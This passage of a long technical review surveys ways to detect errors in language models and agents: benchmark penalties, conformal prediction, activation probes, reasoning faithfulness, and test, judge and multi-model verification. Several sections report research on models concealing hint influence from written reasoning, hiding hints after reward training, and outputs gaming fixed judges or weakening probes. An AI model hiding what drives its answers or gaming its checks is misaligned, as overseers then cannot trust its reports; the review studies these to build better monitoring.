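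Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions of existing benchmarks and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 90% gives 9. This is the same calculation as the deferral rule, with the benchmark's designers setting the penalty for an error.

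The *Nature* version tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined to answer more often as the stated target rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they still scored below zero. Models do little better when the penalty isn't stated. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a 2025 index that subtracts one point per error, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero.

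Moon's November 2026 study of 12 versions of small open models found that a model can decline more often without following the target. At a target of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one point, so the models were responding to the suggested wording and not to the number. Larger models do respond somewhat to the target, as the *Nature* results show, so a fair test should check several targets and which questions the model declines.

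Nobody has shown how much of the guessing comes from benchmark scores, since that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring. There is some direct evidence that rewards matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence target, so a model that does well when given one may still guess in everyday use.

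### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score of any quality into a guarantee about error rates. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to three ways of handling an airline request: refund, travel credit or refusal. The airline wants a list of options that contains the right one at least 90% of the time.

It first collects a calibration set, say 99 past requests for which staff have determined the right option. For each request, it calculates a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. It then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. In general, for n cases and an allowed error rate α, this is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that score is 0.7, the list for each new request contains every option with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

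The guarantee follows from the ranks of the scores. If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right option is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor model produces longer lists.

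The airline might let the agent act whenever the list has only one option, but the 90% doesn't apply to those cases alone. Out of a thousand requests, about 100 lists may miss the right option. If 600 lists have a single option and all the misses are among them, the agent is wrong on one in six of the requests it acts on.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted the method to written answers. They split each answer into claims and give each claim a confidence score. For each answer in the calibration set, they find the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) sets out formally. If an answer's only false claim has a confidence of 0.7, for example, the cutoff has to be just above 0.7. They then take the 90th smallest of 99 such cutoffs and delete every claim below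 it from new answers. At least 90% of the shortened answers should contain no false claims. However, the method also deletes true claims with low confidence, and it counts an answer with every claim deleted as a success.

For agents, *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) combines conformal prediction with training to meet a user-set reliability level at the lowest cost. Guaranteeing each step separately gives a much weaker guarantee for the whole run. If each of 20 steps has a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%, the errors could all fall in different runs, so only 80% of runs are guaranteed to be free of errors, and at 5% per step the guarantee drops to zero.

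### An average guarantee

A conformal guarantee is an average over cases like those in the calibration set, so it gives no assurance about any particular output. For example, if partly flown trips make up a tenth of requests, the airline's lists could be wrong for all of them and right for every other trip, and still meet the 90% target exactly.

Better mathematics can't fully remove this limit. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee coverage for every individual input. For numerical predictions, such a guarantee would require ranges that are infinitely wide on average. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes newer methods that aim for guarantees between average coverage and coverage for every input. An airline that knows partly flown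 trips are a problem can calibrate them separately and get a 90% guarantee for that group, but it can't do this for a group it hasn't identified.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the true coverage for a particular set typically varies by about 3 percentage points either way, and a larger set would reduce this variation. A change in the requests is harder to deal with. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the guarantee may be lost if the requests change drastically, as they would if a storm stranded passengers halfway through their trips. Moon found a similar problem with an ordinary cutoff based on P(True). When it was tuned on one set of trivia questions and applied to another with a target of 75%, it did worse than offering the model the option to abstain.

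## Can a model's internal workings show that an output is wrong?

Stated confidence and repeated sampling rely on what a model outputs, but the calculations behind an output can also contain signs of a mistake. A language model passes each token through dozens of layers, each of which produces several thousand numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record these activations and look for patterns that accompany errors.

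The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations from outputs that people or software have already marked right or wrong. It calculates:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The result, p, estimates the chance that the output is wrong. Training the probe adjusts only w and b, so the model doesn't change. If a probe works on new outputs, the activations contain information related to correctness, though the model may not use that information when it answers.

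### Finding invented facts

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers:

1. The model writes detailed answers to thousands of questions, including requests for biographies, legal cases and references.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet picks out each name, date, citation or similar item and searches the web for it. Items that it finds to be wrong or can't verify count as invented.
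3. Training adjusts the probe to give high scores to tokens in invented items and low scores to the rest. Sometimes only part of an item is wrong, such as the last digits of a year, so later training uses only the highest-scoring token in each item.
4. The researchers test the probe on answers to separate questions, again using each item's highest score.

A second version also trains small adapters inside the model, which improves detection but can change what the model writes. The table shows each method's discrimination on answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

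| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on the medical or mathematical tests. They also use far less compute than semantic entropy, which needed ten extra samples per item, because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Asking two Llama models whether their own sentences contained false information worked fairly well on trivia (scores of 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly on long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

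Probes outperform simpler methods less consistently on short answers. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe scored 0.92 on trivia, slightly below the 0.94 for a simpler measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

A discrimination of 0.90 still allows many mistakes. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of correct items, the better probe detected 72% of the invented items in long factual answers. If six of an answer's 60 items were invented, the probe would detect about four of them and wrongly flag about five of the 54 correct ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop doubtful answers to factual questions, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

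Some of the measured errors may come from the labels. In a check with 904 planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that the signal of whether an answer is correct is strongest in the tokens that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On trivia answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a probe scored 0.85 on the last of these tokens and 0.71 on the final token of the response. Asking the model whether its answer was true, a method called P(True), scored 0.66.

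A probe also scored 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. At that point, the probe can only detect that the model is likely to answer wrongly, so some of its success on finished answers may come from detecting hard questions.

To separate the two effects, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the best probe score. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model usually gave wrong or inconsistent answers. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, even when the model rarely gave the right one.

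### Confident errors with little trace

Probes are much worse at detecting errors that a model repeats. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to distinguish questions that a model consistently answered wrongly from all other questions, and the probes' discrimination scores were only 0.59 to 0.67.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model's activations can reveal some false outputs but not others. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text. A model can use this association to complete a true sentence about where Obama taught law or a false one about where he was born. The calculation is similar in both cases, so the activations give little sign of which sentence is false. If the model instead guesses the birthplace of someone obscure, the calculation looks quite different from ordinary recall.

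To identify association-driven errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as association-driven. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, three kinds of probe scored 0.58 to 0.69 on these errors and 0.91 to 0.93 on the others. Methods that compare repeated answers also did poorly on association-driven errors. A probe could therefore also miss the airline agent's mistakes on partly flown trips if they came from such an association.

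Association-driven errors made up about 16% of the Llama model's mistakes, but about 29% of its mistakes about the most popular subjects. These results come from short factual sentences and small models, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Confident errors are likely to matter more as models improve. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that most of the errors models still make are confident ones, because models now express uncertainty more often.

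The choice of probe matters too. *PARALLAX* (2026) retested published methods and found that five performed near chance on every dataset. Two others averaged 0.88 on one test across twelve models, even though right and wrong answers had almost the same output probabilities in the study's other tests. Internal signals can therefore add information, but an airline can't assume that a published detector will work.

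### Transfer to new subjects

A probe trained on one kind of error may not detect another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely beat a simple score based on output probabilities, except when the test task required skills similar to those in the training task.

More recent results vary. *DRIFT* (2026) reports discrimination scores of 0.72 to 0.93 when its detector moved between four question-answering datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes scored above 0.95 on familiar kinds of statement but failed to detect false answers given to please a user. A probe trained on another kind of lying scored 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which means it usually ranked them in the wrong order. Training on all the kinds together restored high scores.

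Varied training data therefore helps only with the kinds of error that someone has thought to include. Small changes in wording are another risk. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrases and typing errors can affect probes.

Probes transfer more easily between models. Obeso and colleagues ran text written by one model through another and applied the second model's probe. Discrimination was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the second model's own text. A company that can't see a commercial model's activations could therefore check that model's answers with a probe on an open model, though it would have to run the open model too. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller models lacked the facts to recognise some correct statements.

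### Wrong tool calls and failing runs

An airline's AI agent can cancel the wrong booking by giving the cancellation tool someone else's valid reservation number. The software would accept the request because the number has the right format. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could catch wrong tool calls, including this kind, in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They ran 18 open models on 750 requests each and excluded the least accurate models from the main analysis.

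Most probes scored above 0.80, and probes on the largest models did best. A baseline that used only the probabilities of the tokens in the call averaged 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. Many probes still scored above 0.75 on types of error they had not been trained on.

The tests used single calls with clear instructions, which are easier than a long customer conversation. Hostile inputs can also reverse the ranking of methods. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari, 2026) trained probes on normal runs of a Qwen model. Three simple uncertainty scores beat the probes when the test inputs contained attempts to override the system's instructions.

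Predicting whether a whole run will fail is even harder, and high published scores can mislead. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks. An agent solves one task in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. A predictor that assigns a higher risk to every run of the harder task has a discrimination of 0.90 across all 20 runs. But it can't distinguish successful runs from failed runs of the same task, so its discrimination within each task is 0.5.

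When the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early warnings scored 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping suspicious runs early became worthwhile only when scores reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal improved later in the run, but by then an airline agent might already have cancelled a booking. For now, such predictors are more useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent than for deciding when to interrupt it.

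### Probes in deployed systems

Google has deployed probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect misuse rather than wrong answers, but their deployment shows that probes are cheap enough to run in a large commercial service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes performed about as well as a language model used as a classifier and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

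Combining the probe with the language model gave a lower measured error rate than either method alone, although the uncertainty was wide. The software accepted the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and sent the other 8% of cases to the language model. The same arrangement could check an agent's answers if a probe for wrong answers can reliably sort out the easy cases.

When a probe averages its scores over a long document, thousands of harmless words can hide one harmful passage. Using the highest scores instead reduced this problem. Ordinary changes in how a service runs the model seem less serious. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that, for a fixed input, probes still worked when the number of requests processed together or the numerical precision changed. *Undercurrent* (2026) provides software that lets a probe stop a live model while it is generating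 text.

### Checking the structure of a calculation

A probe can flag an error without showing what caused it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect faulty reasoning steps from the structure of the model's calculation. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, which imitate the original parts using a small number of active features that people can often interpret. For each written step, they drew an attribution graph, a map of which words and features most influenced the output. They then trained a classifier to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones using graph properties such as the number of active features and how strongly those features were connected.

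| Task | Linear probe | Best other method | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| School word problems | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The comparison may understate how well linear probes work, because it averaged the activations over each step, whereas Orgad and colleagues got much better results from the answer tokens alone. The graph method also had trouble with rare errors. To catch 95% of the errors in the logic task, it had to flag 79% of the correct steps. Only 0.2% of steps were wrong, so in a thousand steps it would raise about 790 false alarms to find two errors.

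The graphs were more useful for diagnosis. When the model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and reached 105. The classifier flagged that step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. After the researchers switched this feature off, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. This is direct evidence, though from only one case, that the feature helped cause the error.

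Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking. It also transfers poorly, since a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on word problems. Even when an attribution graph helps, its explanation is incomplete. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that such graphs track how strongly one part of a model influences another, but don't give the full calculation and can misjudge the size of the influence.

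### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps provide another way to check the models. Reasoning is sound if its steps are true and support the conclusion, and faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Pan and colleagues require a reliable system's reasoning to be sound.

Suppose an airline's AI agent approves a refund because the customer insists that the ticket is refundable, but its written reasoning mentions only fare rules that do allow the refund. That reasoning is sound but unfaithful. If the agent instead refuses because it has misread the flight date, and gives that date as its reason, the reasoning is faithful but unsound. A reviewer can check the date against the booking, but can't tell from the text that the customer's remark influenced the approval. The same influence could lead to a wrong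 refund next time.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' reasoning by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model changed its answer to follow a hint, faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the test with 12 open models. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. The results varied more with the training method than with the model's size.

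The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A reviewer who reads only the final answers would also see fewer acknowledgements. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning without them, on standard benchmarks. For agents, the faithfulness of the reasoning also depends on the source of the influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) placed a user's preference either in a message or in a tool's output, and either stated it or left it to be inferred. In conditions where models more often followed the preference without mentioning it, a monitor that read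 the transcript was also worse at detecting its influence.

A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it in its written reasoning, because the hint requires no working out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with encoded hints, some of which took several steps to solve. The models tended to write out how they used a hint, even when they could have decoded it silently. Written reasoning may therefore reveal more about long calculations than tests with simple hints suggest.

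### When the decision comes first

Activations can show whether a model settles on an answer before it finishes writing its reasons. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could predict the final answer to easy recall questions much earlier than a monitor reading the text. The gap was smaller on difficult science questions, where the written steps seemed to contribute more to the answer.

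Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) could sometimes predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, before it had written any reasoning. Altering those activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

Some decisions form later. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model had to choose whether to act. For the first three quarters of its reasoning, probes scored 0.64 to 0.68, hardly better than a text-only baseline. At the end, the score jumped to 0.98. But a probe at the end may be picking up what the model has just written, so its agreement with the stated reason doesn't prove that the reason came first.

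Even so, activations can reveal influences that the text leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a probe applied before any reasoning matched a monitor that read all the reasoning at predicting whether the model used a hint. A probe applied after the reasoning outperformed the monitor. An airline has good reason to stop an action if the written reasoning contains a wrong step, but a convincing explanation is only weak evidence that the action is right.

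### Training on the signal

A developer may want to use a probe's score as a reward so that the model learns to make fewer errors, but training may improve the score without improving the answers. In *Features as Rewards*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this when training Google's Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims, and the model learned to correct or withdraw them. Other probes scored these attempts using activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations.

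The complete system made 58% fewer false claims when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims initially, while 35 came from improvements in later text once corrections appeared in the answer and 13 from the corrections themselves. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

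After training, the probes that scored corrections worked equally well on the new model's activations. The probes that flagged claims were right 85% of the time but found only 56% of the false claims. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might still teach the model to get high scores without being correct.

Other evidence supports this concern. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites studies in which rewarding a model for deception during training made probes less accurate, and a study in which a change of writing style alone reduced their accuracy to chance. Written reasoning can also become less informative. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models in training for exploiting hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A developer who trains on either signal therefore needs newly labelled outputs from the trained model to check whether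 the signal still detects errors.

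## How well do tests, other models and repeated attempts catch errors?

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as a software test, another model, a proof checker or a person. A separate verifier can use evidence from outside the system that produced the output, whereas a model's confidence and activations come from that same system.

Checking an output is often easier than producing it. To plan a trip through five cities on a fixed budget, an agent may have to search thousands of combinations of flights, but anyone can check a finished plan by adding up the fares and comparing the connection times. Checking that no cheaper plan exists, however, can take as much work as the original search. A verifier also needs the right information. If it has only the agent's message to a customer, it can't detect that the agent misread the travel date.

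A code change must work for every input to be correct, so a reviewer can reject it by finding one input on which it fails. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code-reviewing model found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that the code-writing model had used. The test covered only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it can't measure how many others the reviewer missed. Cutting the reviewer's token budget reduced its performance more on code written by models than on code written by people.

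### False acceptance

Suppose an airline agent produces 1,000 results a day, of which 700 are right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right results and 20% of the wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). The verifier then accepts 665 right results and 60 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted results are right.

If only 100 of the thousand results are right, the same verifier lets through 95 right results and 180 wrong ones, and only 35% of the accepted results are right. In general, the share is:

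a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × f)

Here, a is the share of results that are right, s is the share of right results the verifier accepts, and f is the false acceptance rate. Reaching 92% with the weaker agent would require cutting the verifier's false acceptance rate from 20% to about 1%. The same verifier may therefore work well with one agent and be nearly useless with another.

### Retrying until a result passes

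Software can run an agent again whenever the verifier rejects a result, as long as no action takes effect before acceptance. Each attempt by the weaker agent has a 27.5% chance of being accepted, so it takes 3.6 attempts on average to get an accepted result. But an accepted result has a 35% chance of being right, no matter how many attempts it took. Retrying can therefore raise the share of requests that end with a right, accepted result from 9.5% to at most 35%.

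Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much imperfect tests limit the gains from repeated attempts at short programming problems. They used each problem's original tests as the verifier, then a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct. One program, for example, was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more incorrect programs that passed the original tests, and several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

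The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. Easy problems pass early, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones. Suppose half of the airline's requests are easy, with a 70% chance of a right result, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Of the results accepted on the first attempt, 76% are right. If the software retries every rejected request until it passes, the share that are right falls to 63%. Per thousand requests, accepted right results rise from 380 to 631, but wrong ones rise from 120 to 369. If a wrong result costs the airline twice as much as a right one earns, it should stop after the first attempt.

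When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for accepting a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even without counting the computation used. With smaller penalties, the best number varied widely between models, because wrong acceptances rose much more slowly for some than for others. This limit on useful attempts doesn't apply when the verifier never accepts a wrong output, as with a proof checker.

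### Adding a second verifier

An airline could require two verifiers to accept each result. If both have the error rates above and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 4% of wrong results (0.2 × 0.2) and 90% of right ones. With an agent that is right 70% of the time, 98% of the accepted results are right. But if the two verifiers always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 92%.

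Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the verifiers have false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both accept a wrong output is:

f₁f₂ + ρ × √(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

The table applies it to the airline's thousand results and assumes the same correlation when the verifiers reject right results.

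| Correlation of mistakes | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 98% |
| 0.26 | 24 | 96% |
| 0.36 | 29 | 96% |
| 1 | 60 | 92% |

The middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured when 15 open models judged the same claims, using probes to read the judgments from the models' activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Different-family pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of probe, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. In the airline example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 prevents about five wrong acceptances, while improving both verifiers so that they accept 15% of wrong results instead of 20% prevents about nine.

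Software can detect some errors that two models share without having the right answers. It gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false claim, the test misses the error because their answers are consistent, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

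### How often models make the same mistakes

Different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

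A majority vote therefore gains much less than the number of voters suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth roughly this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With a measured correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of those cases may be ambiguous sentences rather than clear mistakes, because people often disagree about this kind of question.

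Results are similar for questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often chose a wrong answer instead.

No method of choosing among models' answers can help when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics and programming problems, correlations between pairs of models greatly underestimated how often every model failed. But on multiple-choice versions of difficult science questions, nearly every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a panel of models look more useful than it would be for open-ended work.

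Asking one model repeatedly adds even less variety. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate unknown quantities. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Averaging 30 answers removed the random variation between them, but not their shared error. By Kohli's formula, 30 answers from different models are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

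Review by a different model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, and Song could not verify all the records of the original model's reviews.

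### Software tests

Running a program is a more independent check than asking a second model, because the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the affected code from tests that run it but accept a superficially correct result.

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. It uses hidden tests to check whether an agent's fix works. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) checked fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 against formal specifications of what the code should do. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still failed on at least one input.

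Extra tests find some of these failures, but the right behaviour isn't always clear. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Running all of the projects' own tests exposed 68 wrong fixes. Automatically generated tests found 260 fixes that behaved differently from the developers' solution, including 215 that the projects' tests had not caught. The auditors examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

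A project's maintainers also require more than passing the tests. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing fixes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The technology news site The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for code that didn't work properly, not for poor style. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

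Tests can reject correct work too. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged 13% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, and 58% of those that take more than an hour, as having tests that check for details missing from the bug report. OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests can fail a different but equally good solution. For an airline, false rejections mostly waste time, but if they are common, staff may start to ignore the verifier.

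### Models as judges

Many outputs, such as a reply to a complaint, have no test that software can run. Developers often use a language model to judge them, or a reward model, which is trained to score answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measured error rates for both. The table shows two examples from mathematics, with a calculation of how many accepted answers would be right.

| | Language model as judge | AceMath-7B reward model |
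|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 33.6% | 2.0% |
| Right answers rejected | 16.2% | 39.2% |
| Accepted answers that are right, if 70% of all answers are | 85% | 99% |
| Accepted answers that are right, if 10% of all answers are | 22% | 77% |

The reward model rejects far more right answers, but the answers it accepts are much more likely to be right. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different answers. Researchers also created the reward model's wrong answers by deliberately introducing errors, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

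Models used as judges tend to accept mistakes they would make. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that is wrong about a question marks the right answer as an error. Using a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models made many of the same errors as language models, so using one type to back up the other helped little.

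Current models are better at grading but still imprecise. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found that most leading models gave marks close to those of human graders but seldom exactly the same. Such marks may be accurate enough to rank proofs, but not to decide whether a proof is completely correct.

A judge's error rate can also change when outputs are optimised to pass it. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which submitting a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of an answer raised the false acceptance rate to 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 14.6% with GPT-4o. Both are old models, but the risk applies to any system that trains or retries against a fixed judge, because that process favours whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers.

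### Combining weak verifiers

Verifiers of differing quality can work well together if the better ones are given more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a method that estimates each verifier's quality mainly from how often it agrees with the others.

A simplified example shows why this is possible. Suppose half of all answers are right, and three verifiers, X, Y and Z, make independent mistakes that are equally likely on right and wrong answers. X and Y agree 74% of the time, X and Z 58%, and Y and Z 56%. If each verifier's accuracy is written as (1 + c)/2, two verifiers agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2. The product c₁c₂ is then 0.48 for X and Y, 0.16 for X and Z, and 0.12 for Y and Z. Multiplying the two products that involve X and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of X's c.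 So c is 0.8 and X is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for Y and 60% for Z, without anyone checking an answer.

Weaver uses a more general version of this calculation and estimates how many answers are right overall from a small set of checked ones. It combined 33 open models to choose the best of the 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

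| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between a perfect choice of answer and the actual choice the generation-verification gap. Weaver left a gap of about 4 points, compared with almost 20 when the most common answer was chosen. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to imitate Weaver's scores. This model kept nearly all of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by more than 99.9%.

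Kohli found much smaller gains from weighting, which recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors. This is probably because Kohli's nine judges had similar accuracy, while the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points, so weighting could help more. Shared errors also undermine the method, because verifiers that make the same errors often agree and therefore look accurate. As expected, each verifier added to Weaver helped less than the one before.

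Weaver always selects one of the 100 answers, even when all of them are wrong. About one in eight of its selections was wrong, so an airline that wanted to act on them without review would need a cutoff for rejecting the best answer when it isn't good enough.

### Code review at OpenAI

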